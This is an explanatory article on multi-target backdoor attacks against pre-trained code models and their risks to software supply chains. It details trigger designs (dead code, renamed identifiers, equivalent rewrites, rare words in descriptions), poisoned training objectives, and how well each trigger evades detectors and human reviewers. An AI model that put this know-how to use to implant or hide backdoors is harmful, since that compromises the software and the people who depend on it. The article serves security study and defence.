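# Multi-target backdoor attacks on pre-trained code models and the risks to software supply chains

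## Code models, backdoors and the path from model to software

A pre-trained code model is a neural network trained on a large body of source code that others then adapt to particular programming tasks. A backdoor in such a model is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into it and that appears only when the input contains a pattern that person chose. A multi-target attack puts several backdoors into one model, so the attacker can choose among effects and tasks after others have started using the model.

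Suppose a software team wants a tool that warns of vulnerable functions. Training a model from scratch would cost too much, so the team downloads a checkpoint, a file of saved model weights, from a public model hub such as Hugging Face. The team then trains the model further on functions that its own engineers have marked as vulnerable or safe. Nobody has tampered with those examples, and the finished tool does about as well in tests as any other. But whoever published the checkpoint built in a backdoor that makes the tool label any function safe if it contains a certain harmless-looking line, which doesn't change what the function does. Anyone who knows the line can add it to flawed code and get that code past the check.

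In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a backdoored version of CodeT5, a code model from 2021. After further training on clean data, it judged 64.43% of ordinary functions correctly, against 64.67% for a copy without the backdoor. With the attacker's line inserted, it gave whichever label the attacker had chosen about 99% of the time. Neither copy is a very accurate detector. Misjudging about a third of functions can also help hide a backdoor, since one more wrong answer is no reason to suspect an attack.

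### Models and tasks

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of a model's training, and it needs no human labels. In one common task, the model must restore stretches of code that have been hidden. Li and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens, the short pieces into which a model splits its input. They used CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code in six programming languages, with 2.1 million pieces of code that have descriptions in ordinary language and 4.1 million that don't.

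Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task or style. That task is called the downstream task. The model keeps most of what it learned in pre-training, so fine-tuning takes little compute, but a backdoor hidden in the checkpoint may also survive.

Code models of this period nearly all use the transformer, a type of network in which the representation of each token draws on other tokens around it. They come in three designs:

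- Encoder-only models, such as CodeBERT (2020), let every token draw on every other token, before and after it. They turn a piece of code into numbers that summarise it well, and they suit tasks that end in a label.
- Decoder-only models let each token draw only on itself and on what came before, and predict the next token. Repeating that step produces code, so the design suits completion. Most of today's large language models use it.
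- Encoder-decoder models, such as PLBART and CodeT5 (both 2021), read the input with an encoder and write the output with a decoder. They can do both kinds of work, and Li and colleagues chose them as targets for that reason.

A code understanding task outputs a label. In defect detection, for example, the model receives a function and classifies it as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". A code generation task outputs code, such as a C# translation of a Java function. An attacker targeting defect detection only has to push the model towards one of two answers, but one targeting translation has to make the model write a whole function that looks right and has the flaw in the intended place.

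### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it, and its payload is the output or action the attacker wants when the trigger appears. In the opening case, the trigger is the harmless-looking line and the payload is the label "safe".

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, a systematic review of 68 papers that appeared between 2018 and August 2024, write down what an attacker who controls training asks of the model. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for weights $\theta^*$ that minimise

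$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell\big(f(x;\theta^*),\,y\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(x^*,y^*)\sim D^*}\,\ell\big(f(x^*;\theta^*),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\ell$ measures how far its output is from the desired one. $D$ holds ordinary examples, each an input $x$ with its right answer $y$. $D^*$ holds poisoned examples, each an input $x^*$ with the trigger inserted, paired with the payload $y^*$. The left-hand term penalises mistakes on ordinary code, and the right-hand one penalises failure to deliver the payload. Backdoors are easy to make in large part because this is ordinary training with some extra examples mixed in.

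Clean performance measures how well the backdoored model does its ordinary task when no trigger is present. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. In code generation, a model might insert the intended flaw but garble everything around it, so Li and colleagues report both statement-level success, which counts only the attacked statement, and function-level success, which also requires the rest of the function to be correct.

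A backdoor, like an ordinary bug, makes software misbehave under particular conditions, but an attacker has chosen those conditions. A programmer who finds the line causing a bug can read and correct it, whereas a backdoor in a neural network is stored in the weights, of which even CodeT5 has many millions. Testing reveals the backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger, and the attacker will have picked a trigger that makes this very unlikely.

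An adversarial example is an input with small changes, such as a renamed variable or a few lines that never run, that lead a model to a wrong answer. It can look exactly like an input containing a backdoor trigger, and the difference is in how the model was trained. An adversarial example exploits a weakness left by training that nobody tampered with, and the attacker has to search for it. A backdoor trigger works because someone trained the model to associate it with a payload, so the same trigger works on many inputs.

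The distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples is not always sharp. Of the 56 papers on attacks in the review, 40 deal with adversarial examples and 16 with backdoors. Chen and colleagues include among the 16 PELICAN, a 2023 system that searches for triggers in models that nobody has tampered with. On models that analyse compiled programs, PELICAN caused misclassification in 86.09% of attempts by inserting three instructions. If a backdoor has to be put into the model by a person, these triggers belong with adversarial examples. They show that a model can react to a trigger without an attacker having trained it to do so.

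Prompt injection requires no tampering with the model. The attacker writes instructions into text that a language model will read, such as a comment in a file, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The injected text has to mean something, because it works by asking for what the attacker wants, whereas a backdoor trigger can be meaningless and normally does nothing on a clean model. Vassilev, in slides on the website of the US standards institute NIST, classifies backdoors that come with open models as training-time attacks and manipulation of a model already in use as inference-time attacks.

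### What the attacker needs

Li and colleagues name three requirements for a backdoor in a published model. The first is that the model keeps its ordinary function, because a model that performs worse than its competitors attracts few users and may draw scrutiny. This requirement appears to be the easy one to meet. Chen and colleagues describe a 2021 attack on code completion models that reduced accuracy by between 1.6% and 2% when the attackers fine-tuned an existing model, and did not reduce it when they trained one from scratch.

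The payload also has to be reliable, which is hard to ensure in a base model that others will adapt. After the attacker publishes the model, users train it further before putting it to use. The attacker cannot control that training and can only guess at its data and task.

An attacker has to hide both the backdoor and its trigger. The backdoor is stored in the model's weights, where defenders can try to disable it without knowing the trigger. A reviewer, a compiler or a static analysis tool (a program that examines code without running it) may spot the trigger in source code. Attacks on models of ordinary language often use a rare word as the trigger, but a stray word may stop a program from running, so a trigger in code has to leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

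An attacker cannot easily make a trigger that is inconspicuous, reliable and effective across several tasks. Chen and colleagues find that the less conspicuous triggers, most of which rename identifiers in the code, generally succeed less often than a fixed piece of dead code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect. Many of them also work for only one task.

What an attacker can do depends on their access. An attacker with little access can only slip samples into training data, which is called data poisoning. Usually they publish doctored code where model builders collect training data, mainly on GitHub. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) assumes this kind of attacker, who can study public code collections but has no access to the victim's private data, training infrastructure or model parameters. Chen and colleagues summarise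 a 2022 experiment on models that describe code and suggest method names, in which the attack still succeeded at a high rate with only 1% of the training data poisoned. But an attacker limited to data poisoning cannot be sure that anyone has collected the samples, and cannot test the victim's model before its release.

An attacker who trains and publishes the whole model, an approach called model poisoning, is far better placed. This attacker controls both terms in the formula above and has time to try out triggers and check clean performance before uploading the model. Li and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who loses control only when the victim begins fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues consider published backdoored models the greater threat, though 13 of the 16 backdoor papers study data poisoning and only 4 study model poisoning, with one covering both. Chen and colleagues' argument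 about what the attacker can do seems right, but it assumes that victims will download a model from someone they have no particular reason to trust.

What an attacker can access also affects how far the attack spreads. Poisoning a dataset for defect detection harms only the applications trained on that dataset. CodePoisoner, one of the attacks in the review, works this way. It poisons data for defect detection, clone detection (deciding whether two programs do the same thing) and code repair, with an average success rate of 98%, but each backdoor affects only the task whose data contained it.

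If the checkpoint of a shared base model contains a backdoor, different teams may turn it into a defect detector, a translator and a repair tool that all have the backdoor, even if none of the teams used a poisoned dataset. A backdoor is task-agnostic if the attacker implants it without knowing the downstream task. Of the 16 methods, the review describes only that of Li and colleagues as task-agnostic. It is also a multi-target attack, with different triggers for different kinds of task. Li and colleagues concede that this breadth makes their backdoors less harmful than an attack designed for one particular scenario, and that a person who checks the output by hand can find and remove the faults.

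### From the model hub to shipped software

The software supply chain is everything that goes into a piece of software, including libraries, build tools, development tools and now models. A backdoored checkpoint enters the chain early, when a team downloads it from a hub, fine-tunes it and builds it into a tool, such as one that screens proposed changes or translates old Java code to C#. Developers use the tool and commit the results to their project's shared history. If the project is a library, programs that depend on it take in the new version, sometimes automatically. The people who run those programs will probably never learn that a model was involved.

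With a code understanding model, someone submits vulnerable code that contains the trigger, and the tool lets it through. A code generation model writes the flaw itself if the trigger appears in the code or description it is working from. In both cases the attacker needs a way to get the trigger into the tool's input, and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can use the finished application. That assumption is much more easily met for an open-source project that accepts contributions from strangers than for a tool that runs only inside one company.

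Once the flawed code is in the project, it runs like any other code and no longer depends on the trigger or the model, so deleting the checkpoint does not repair it. The team also has no easy way to tell what else needs checking unless it recorded which changes the tool wrote or approved.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments on small models from 2020 to 2023, which few programmers would choose today. Programmers now work mostly with general-purpose large language models and with coding agents, programs in which such a model edits files and runs commands to finish a task. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. They reported that agents had written, on average, about 47% of their previous month's work code without human help. The figure is self-reported and JetBrains sells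 coding tools, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

The change makes the attack in the opening case harder to repeat. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) notes that outsiders usually cannot reach the training data or training process of a large model that a company runs as a service, and that researchers have turned towards attacks during use or light customisation. A developer who uses a commercial coding agent is not running a stranger's checkpoint. But people still download models from public hubs and fine-tune them, so a backdoored model from an unknown publisher can still affect the code that developers commit.

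## Triggers hidden in code and comments

The rare words used as triggers in ordinary text don't suit source code, because a stray word can stop a program from running. A Java program won't compile with such a word between two of its lines, and a Python program stops when it reaches an undefined name.

An attacker needs a trigger that doesn't break the program containing it. Li, Li and colleagues point out in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) that people who assemble training data can easily reject files that don't compile. An attacker who wants to get flawed code past a defect detector also needs that code to run afterwards.

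Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, describe a backdoor as a pair of functions. The function $t$ inserts the trigger into a program $x$, and the function $r$ turns the right output $y$ into the one the attacker wants. For a model $F$, the success rate is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[F(t(x)) = r(y)\big]$$

The models learned the backdoor easily when $r$ gave the same output for every program, but when $r$ made a small change to each correct output, the attack's success rate stayed below 70% even with a tenth of the training data poisoned.

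### Code that never runs

The triggers in that 2020 work are small pieces of dead code. A harmless example in Python:

```python
def area(r):
    if sin(r) < -2:
        print("note")
    return 3.14 * r * r
```

The sine of a number always lies between −1 and 1, so the condition is false for any `r`, and the function returns the same area as it would without the two extra lines. Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can see that the `print` line never runs, and may well wonder why it is there.

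A simple compiler pass can delete a branch if it can work out in advance that the condition is false, as with `1 < 0`. The condition in the example calls the sine function, and the pass has no information about which numbers that function can return. It keeps the branch, because deleting it would be a mistake if the function ever returned −3. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that clang, a widely used C compiler, failed to detect that such a condition is always false even at its highest optimisation level. JBMC, a tool for proving facts about Java programs, also failed. Those were the tools of 2020, and a compiler writer could add a rule for sine, but an attacker could use many other arithmetic conditions that are always false. A code model also takes the source text as input, not the compiler's output, so the pass protects the model only if someone first uses it to clean the source.

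In their 2023 multi-target attack, Li and colleagues also used dead code as triggers: `if` statements whose condition is always false and assertions whose condition is always true.

Dead code is easy for people to spot. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave three software engineers samples of 375 Python functions and asked them to find the poisoned ones. When every poisoned function contained the same dead statement, the engineers found all of them, in 44 minutes on average. One engineer noticed an exception-handling line he had seen before, then found the rest with his editor's search.

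### Renamed identifiers

An identifier is a name that a programmer gives to a function or variable. The compiler uses these names only to tell which function or variable is meant, so an attacker can change one without affecting the program's behavior, as long as they change it everywhere it occurs and choose a name that isn't already in use.

CodePoisoner, an attack by Li, Li and colleagues, uses this method alongside dead code. Three of its four strategies insert names or statements prepared in advance, such as a method name or a variable declaration. In the fourth, a language model writes a statement that fits the surrounding code. The attack achieved an average success rate of 98% by poisoning only 2% of the training data. In one example, renaming a single method makes a clone detector miss a copied routine, which could help a plagiarist avoid detection.

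BadCode (2023) attacks code search, where a programmer types a description and the model ranks pieces of code by how well they match. The attacker picks a common search word and generates a trigger for it, a short addition to a function or variable name. The poisoned training data pairs queries containing the word with code containing the trigger. An ordinary user's search for the word then moves the attacker's code up the list, with no further action by the attacker. According to Chen and colleagues, BadCode outperformed dead-code triggers by 60% on search models built on CodeBERT and CodeT5. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (December 2025) reports that BadCode lifted vulnerable code into the top 11% of results by changing one name.

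*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) argues that renaming is the more serious threat because people and static analysis tools easily find inserted statements. But a reviewer may still notice a strange name, and a defender can remove the trigger without finding it by replacing all variable names with standard ones before the model processes the code. Li and colleagues rejected renaming as a trigger in 2023 because of this defense. The defense probably has a drawback, since good names give a model a lot of information about what code does.

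### Names fitted to each input

AFRAIDOOR, an attack that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, chooses different variable names for each piece of code, so a defender who finds one odd name can't rely on searching for it to find the rest. The attacker trains a small model on clean data, hides the local variable names in a function, and calculates which replacements would push the small model most strongly towards the payload. If the payload is about loading data, for example, a variable called `path` might become `data`. The replacements are the trigger, and a larger model trained on enough of these functions learns to associate this kind of naming with the payload.

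Yang and colleagues tested AFRAIDOOR on CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, using two tasks, describing a Python function in words and predicting its name. They poisoned 5% of the training data. Their main detector, spectral signatures, removes the training examples that a model represents internally in the most unusual ways. On average, about 85% of AFRAIDOOR's triggers got past it, compared with fewer than 12% of the dead-code triggers from earlier work. The detector caught 1.42% of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples in the description task and 29.81% in the naming task.

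Yang and colleagues retrained the models after the detector filtered the data. AFRAIDOOR still succeeded on 92.98% of triggered inputs in the description task and 77.05% in the naming task, while success with a fixed piece of dead code as the trigger fell from 100% to about 10%. The three engineers spent an average of 126 minutes looking for AFRAIDOOR's examples and found only 4.45% of them.

The December 2025 study repeated the attack and found it much easier to detect. Spectral signatures caught 81.68% of AFRAIDOOR's examples on CodeT5 and 43.59% on StarCoder, a newer and larger code model. Two groups of ten people, deciding by majority vote, found 58% and 75% of them. The set-up probably explains some of the gap. The newer study poisoned 10% of the training data in its detector test and a quarter of the examples it showed to people, and Yang and colleagues had found that detection gets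 easier as the poisoned share rises. The 85% figure is best treated as a 2023 result for one detector in one set-up.

AFRAIDOOR chooses each name separately, and *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) argues that this makes its triggers weaker than they could be.

### Rewrites that add nothing

Programming languages usually offer several ways to write the same thing. In C, for example, `i++` and `i = i + 1` both add one to a counter. The attack in the December 2025 study replaces a common form with a rare equivalent throughout a piece of code, so there is no dead statement to delete and often no odd name to notice. The study lists 25 such patterns of nine types, including where variables are declared and how loops are written. The code behaves the same as long as the two forms are equivalent in context. The tool that makes the changes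 leaves preprocessor macros alone because rewriting them could produce code that doesn't compile.

A trigger needs to be rare because a model can't learn to treat a pattern as a signal if it is common in ordinary code. In a large public collection of C code, `i = i + 1` appeared in 1.73% of examples and `i++` in 21.13%. When the study used a trigger already present in 60% of the clean training data, average attack success fell below 50%.

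With rare patterns as triggers and 5% of the data poisoned, CodeBERT produced the payload on 93% to nearly 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the task. With 10% poisoned, the range for CodeT5 and StarCoder was 92% to nearly 100%. The study tested older kinds of trigger in the same way, so its results allow a fairer comparison than figures from separate papers.

| Trigger in the December 2025 study | Success on defect detection with 1% poisoned (CodeBERT) | Caught by four detectors, average (CodeT5 / StarCoder) | Found by people (two groups) |
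|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 99.78% | 52% / 62% | 92% / 100% |
| Fixed addition to names | 99.66% | 64% / 54% | 50% / 67% |
| Names fitted to each input (AFRAIDOOR) | 88.41% | 66% / 58% | 58% / 75% |
| Equivalent rewrites | 70.46% | 18% / 21% | 42% / 50% |

The rewrites were the hardest to find on every measure, though people still did better than chance. Of the examples that the two groups flagged in the rewrite sets, 36% and 46% were poisoned, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. The detectors also wrongly flagged roughly 9% of clean examples in the rewrite tests, so a team relying on them would discard a good deal of clean data.

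A trigger made by rewriting code can be undone by rewriting the code again. In the study, converting all code to a different form of the same construct cut attack success from 89% to 7%. But the defender has to guess which construct the attacker used. Standardising an unrelated construct had no effect, and standardising on the attacker's own form raised attack success to 99%. Asking a large language model to tidy the code removed between 48% and 77% of these triggers, depending on the model, compared with at least 78% of every other kind.

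### Rare words in comments and descriptions

Some code models take ordinary language as input, such as a description of a function to write. Rare words can serve as triggers in these tasks because the description doesn't have to compile. Li and colleagues took words that hardly ever occur in a large collection of books and inserted them between the words of the description. Rare words also help the backdoor survive fine-tuning by other people, whose training data will seldom contain these words and is therefore unlikely to change what the model has learned about them.

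Comments are a similar hiding place, because compilers and many static analysis tools ignore them. Chen and colleagues describe an attack called Covert, which puts its poisoned examples in docstrings, the text that documents a Python function. It worked about as well as an earlier attack that put the examples in live code.

A meaningless trigger word in a short description is easy to spot if someone reads it, and software can look for words that make a sentence less fluent. Triggers in comments are even simpler to defend against because a team can delete all the comments without affecting the program, although the model then loses any useful explanations they contained.

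### Fixed and variable triggers

A model learns a fixed trigger quickly because every poisoned example repeats the same association. The repetition also makes the trigger easier to detect, since a defender can search for the repeated text or use a detector to find groups of unusually similar examples. If the trigger varies, the model has to learn what the variants have in common, which usually requires more poisoned examples or lowers the attack's success rate. Varied triggers are also harder to detect because the defender has to find that common pattern without knowing whether one exists.

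Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi compared fixed and variable triggers. Their fixed trigger was a single dead-code statement, and their variable trigger was a new statement generated each time from a small grammar of conditions and messages. They used networks that predate today's code models, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. With 1% of a Java dataset poisoned, the backdoor in one of these networks had a success rate of 99.9% with the fixed trigger and 97.2% with the variable one. Their best detector for that network removed 99.6% of the examples with the fixed trigger, and retraining then eliminated the backdoor. The detector removed only 3.9% of the examples with the variable trigger, and that backdoor worked almost as well after retraining.

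The advantage was unreliable. With 5% of the data poisoned, the same detector found nearly all the examples of both kinds, and in Python it found 99.8% of the variable ones even at 1%. The drawback for the attacker is clearer in the December 2025 figures. With 1% of the data poisoned, the equivalent rewrites score far below dead code (70.46% against 99.78%), but with 10% they come close (95.50% against 99.70%).

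Most of these detection figures measure how well a defender can find poisoned examples in a training set. Someone who downloads a backdoored checkpoint never receives that training set, and can only look for the trigger in the finished tool's inputs or for the backdoor in the weights. An attacker who publishes a whole model therefore has less reason to use a variable trigger, which succeeds less often. Li and colleagues used a small fixed set of triggers, each with its own effect.

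## Implanting several backdoors in one pre-trained model

An attacker who poisons a defect-detection dataset can pair a trigger with the label "safe" because the data already contains that label. Li and colleagues' attack is task-agnostic, so they had no labels to use, but they still wanted each trigger to have a definite effect on any later task. They took part of their solution from attacks on natural-language models.

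### Earlier attacks on text models

BERT, an encoder-only model that Google released in 2018, learns by filling in hidden words. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) poisoned this training by inserting a rare word into a sentence as the trigger and replacing the right answer with a random word. After enough of these examples, BERT forms a bad internal representation of any sentence that contains a trigger, and a tool built on the poisoned model inherits the fault.

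Chen, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data for ten tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering. Performance on most tasks fell by less than 1% without a trigger, but by between 19% and 100% with one. A variant that used antonyms as the wrong answers failed, and the fine-tuned models handled triggered sentences almost normally. The researchers suspect this is because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts, so a model can learn to write "cold" for "hot" without much change in how it represents the sentence.

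BadPre lets an attacker damage a model but not choose which label it outputs, because it treats all its trigger words alike and ties none of them to a particular label. *UOR* (2023), a later paper on the same kind of attack, describes BadPre's purpose as disrupting the model rather than activating specific labels. The results suggest that the disrupted output is not simply random. With a trigger present, the model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases identified no true paraphrases, which looks more like repeating one label than guessing. But which label a task ends up with depends on the user's training, so an attacker who wants vulnerable code labelled "safe" would be relying on luck.

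Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, trained BERT to produce a fixed output vector for each trigger, with each trigger assigned its own vector. BERT adds a special token to the start of every input, and a classifier built on BERT usually reads only the output vector for that token, a list of 768 numbers. When a trigger appears, the backdoored model produces the assigned vector there regardless of the rest of the text, so the classifier gives every input with that trigger the same label. In their illustration, the classifier labels a sentence praising a Harry Potter book as positive, but labels the same praise for *Don Quixote*, whose title is the trigger, as negative.

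The attacker maps different triggers to different vectors, hoping that together they reach every label. With eight triggers, Shen and colleagues reached an average of 95% and 90% of the labels in two four-label tasks. In a nine-label task, where eight triggers could reach at most eight labels, they reached 67.8%. Doubling the number of triggers raised that to 82%.

NeuBA, another attack from 2021, also ties triggers to preset vectors. In Shen and colleagues' own comparison, three versions of NeuBA succeeded on 31% to 36% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning, compared with 78% for their method. They also uploaded backdoored models to Hugging Face, with a clear warning, and report that the company confirmed the threat.

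Neither BadPre nor the fixed vectors let an attacker decide what a model writes, which is what matters most in a tool that produces code.

### What the attacker wants from each kind of task

Li and colleagues define the attacker's goal separately for code understanding and code generation. Let $F$ be the model after the user has fine-tuned it, $X$ an ordinary input, and $I(X,t)$ the same input with the trigger $t$ inserted. For an understanding task the goal is

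$$F(I(X,t)) = k$$

where $k$ is one of the task's labels and depends only on $t$. A function with a serious memory error and a function that adds two numbers should get the same label if both contain the same trigger. The attacker doesn't know during pre-training what the labels will be, or how many there are.

A fixed output would be useless in a generation task. Everyone would notice a translator that returned the same function for every input. The goal is therefore an edit of the correct output $Y$:

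$$F(I(X,t)) = M(Y)$$

If $Y$ consists of the statements $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the attacker is aiming at statement $y_m$, the trigger selects one of three edits:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{insertion:}\quad & y_1, \dots, y_{m-1},\ c,\ y_m, \dots, y_n\\
\text{deletion:}\quad & y_1, \dots, y_{m-1},\ y_{m+1}, \dots, y_n\\
\text{operator change:}\quad & y_1, \dots, y_{m-1},\ \tilde{y}_m,\ y_{m+1}, \dots, y_n
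\end{aligned}
$$

Here $c$ is a faulty piece of code prepared in advance (an infinite loop in the experiments), and $\tilde{y}_m$ is the original statement with its operator swapped for a counterpart. The swaps include `==` with `!=` and `+` with `-`. Swapping `>=` for `>` is more subtle. In one of the paper's examples, a backdoored repair model made that swap in a comparison between `count + 1` and `size`. The result is wrong only when the two are equal, which an ordinary test could easily miss.

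For translation and repair, the attacker chooses $m$ by placing the trigger directly before the statement to be attacked. For instance, the attacker could place it before the line that checks a user's permissions, so that the translated program lacks the check.

### Training the edits

The first of the three training objectives is poisoned denoising, a variant of the standard task of restoring hidden tokens. Li and colleagues insert a trigger before a randomly chosen statement and replace the correct answer with the edited code. Because the trigger's position varies, the model has to learn to make the edit wherever the trigger appears.

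The edited answer modifies the original code, which does not contain the trigger, so the model also learns to omit the trigger from its output. A reviewer who sees only the translated function therefore cannot detect the attack by looking for the trigger.

This exercise involves no translation and no repair. The attack depends on the model carrying the habit over to those tasks after fine-tuning.

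The backdoors also have to carry over between programming languages. The poisoned training data covered Java, JavaScript, Python, PHP, Go and Ruby, but the defect-detection task uses C, and one direction of the translation task starts from C#. The triggers still worked in these two languages. They use the same few mathematical functions in every language, which presumably helped.

The second objective covers models that write code from a description. CodeT5's developers had already trained it to turn descriptions into code and code into descriptions. Li and colleagues used both directions but poisoned only description-to-code. A rare word in the description makes the model either insert the faulty snippet or change the operators.

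A description has no statements, so the position of the trigger word can't indicate which statement to attack. The attacker has to insert the snippet at a random place, and the operator attack has to change every operator in the code. Both attacks are therefore much less precise than in code translation. A function in which every plus has become a minus and every "and" an "or" will usually fail the first time someone runs it. Li and colleagues trained no deletion attack for descriptions.

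The attack poisons only the training examples. Both objectives use cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a model to write text, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the next token of the desired output.

### Fixed vectors and unknown labels

The third objective, poisoned token representation, adapts the method of Shen and colleagues to models with a decoder. In a decoder, only the last token, which marks the end of the sequence, can draw on the whole sequence. Users who want labels from such a model often add a small classifier that takes this token's vector as input, so Li and colleagues control that vector.

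They keep a second copy of the clean model as a reference and freeze it, which means that its weights don't change during training. Let $h(X)$ be the last token's vector in the model under attack, $h'(X)$ the same vector in the frozen copy, and $d$ the number of entries, which is 768 in both PLBART and CodeT5. For an ordinary input the loss is the mean squared error between the two models:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(h_i(X) - h'_i(X)\big)^2$$

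For an input with trigger $t$, the loss measures the distance from a target vector $v$ that belongs to that trigger:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(h_i(I(X,t)) - v_i\big)^2$$

The first loss keeps the model useful. Shen and colleagues warn that without it, the vectors for ordinary text would also drift to the target, and every input would get the same label.

To make the target vectors, the attacker divides the $d$ positions into $m$ equal blocks and sets every position in a block to the same value, either $+1$ or $-1$. This gives $2^m$ different vectors, enough for $2^m$ triggers. Shen and colleagues used $m = 3$ to get eight vectors.

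A small example shows how this can work on a task the attacker has never seen. With $d = 4$ and $m = 2$, there are four vectors. Suppose a user later trains a classifier that computes the score $w \cdot v + b$ and answers "vulnerable" if the score is positive and "safe" if it is negative. Training happens to produce $w = (0.5,\ 0.2,\ -0.1,\ 0.3)$ and $b = 0.1$.

| Target vector | $w \cdot v$ | Score | Label |
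|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 0.9 | 1.0 | vulnerable |
| (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | vulnerable |
| (−1, −1, +1, +1) | −0.5 | −0.4 | safe |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −0.9 | −0.8 | safe |

The attacker fixes the all-plus and all-minus vectors before the classifier exists, but the two still get opposite labels whenever $w \cdot v$ is larger in magnitude than $b$. This is because reversing a vector reverses the sign of $w \cdot v$ and leaves $b$ unchanged.

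The two triggers don't always give different labels. If $b$ were 1.2, the two scores would be 2.1 and 0.3, and both triggers would give "vulnerable". The weights can also cancel out. With $w = (0.5,\ 0.2,\ -0.4,\ -0.3)$ and $b = 0.1$, the all-plus and all-minus vectors both score 0.1. The two mixed vectors would then score 1.5 and −1.3, so an attacker who had trained all four triggers could still choose between the labels. Li and colleagues trained only the all-plus and all-minus vectors, so they had no second pair to use, but they didn't need one because the two triggers gave opposite labels in both of their understanding tasks and with both models.

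A real classifier may also have more than one layer, in which case reversing the input needn't reverse the output. The user usually trains the whole model and not just the classifier, so a triggered input may no longer produce exactly the vector the attacker chose.

The user may also read a different part of the model's output, since some classifiers average the vectors of all the tokens. Shen and colleagues prepared for this by training one trigger for the average and another for the special token, and both worked after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues concede that their backdoor stays inactive if the user has the model write the label as a word, because nothing then reads the last token's vector.

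Even when the backdoors work, the attacker doesn't know in advance which trigger will produce which label, because that depends on the user's data and the classifier's random starting weights. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), a paper on defences, describes the attacker trying triggers one after another on the finished model until one produces the wanted label. With a defect detector, the attacker could submit a few harmless functions with each trigger and note the labels, but only if outsiders can see the detector's output.

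### Seven triggers and one training run

The full attack uses seven triggers.

| Triggers | Form | Tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dead code | Defect detection, clone detection | One target vector each, and so one label each |
| 3 | Dead code | Translation between Java and C#, code repair | Insertion, deletion or operator change |
| 2 | Rare word in a description | Writing Java from a description | Insertion or operator change |

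Li and colleagues started from the published weights of PLBART and CodeT5 and trained each for another 100,000 steps. Poisoned denoising took 70% of the steps, and the other two objectives took 15% each. On four Nvidia A100 processors, training took 60 hours for PLBART and 100 hours for CodeT5. This is little compute by the standards of pre-training, and a university group or a small company could easily afford it.

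Half of the examples in every objective were poisoned. With 1,024 examples per step, each model processed about 51 million poisoned examples, counting repeats. The data-poisoning experiments on code models mostly used poisoning rates between 1% and 10%, and an attacker who plants files on GitHub could not poison half of a large training set.

Such a person cannot implement the third objective, whatever percentage of the training data they poison, because it requires changing the training procedure. A file on GitHub cannot specify which vector a model should produce for its last token.

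To check whether the seven backdoors in one network interfere with each other, Li and colleagues trained versions of PLBART with only the edits or only the vectors. Compared with the full attack, statement-level success in the generation tasks changed by less than three percentage points in either direction, and success in the understanding tasks changed by less than one. So the vectors and the edits interfere little with each other. The test doesn't show how many more triggers a model of this size could hold, or whether the three edits would work better if each were implanted in a separate model.

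### Later attacks and larger models

A weakness of the fixed vectors is that they send every input with a given trigger to nearly the same point, whatever else the input contains. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on defences, plotted BERT's internal representations after the attack of Shen and colleagues and found the triggered inputs in dense clusters, well apart from the ordinary ones.

*SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024), a task-agnostic attack on text models, drops the preset vectors. Like the earlier method, it uses a frozen copy of the clean model to keep the representations of ordinary text from shifting. For triggered text, it uses contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of examples with the same trigger and pushes apart those with different triggers. Training determines the representation for each trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to specify one.

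SynGhost uses five sentence structures as triggers, such as one that starts with a subordinate clause. A paraphrasing program rewrites a sentence into the chosen structure, so there is no strange word to find. BERT represents sentence structure mostly in its middle layers, and the attack trains two extra classifiers on those layers to help the model distinguish the five structures. An attacker couldn't apply these triggers directly to source code, though rewriting code into a rare equivalent form follows the same idea.

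Cheng and colleagues compared SynGhost with the earlier attacks on 17 text-classification tasks. SynGhost succeeded on at least 80% of triggered inputs in all 17 tasks, and Shen and colleagues' method did so in 11. The attacks differed more in their control over labels. On OLID, an offensive-language dataset, the older triggers worked 99.66% of the time, but they all produced the same label. SynGhost's triggers were usually split between the labels. In a film-review task, for example, three led to "negative" and two to "positive".

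That result seems inconsistent with the one Shen and colleagues reported. They reached 95% of the labels in AG News, a news-classification task with four labels, while the older method scored 33% for label coverage on the same task in the SynGhost paper. Much of the gap may come from the scoring. Shen and colleagues count a label as covered if any trigger leads to it. Cheng and colleagues count only triggers that work more than 80% of the time, and they lower a method's score when its triggers concentrate on a few labels. The disagreement is still a reason to treat the opposite-vector argument as probably useful to an attacker, but not guaranteed to work.

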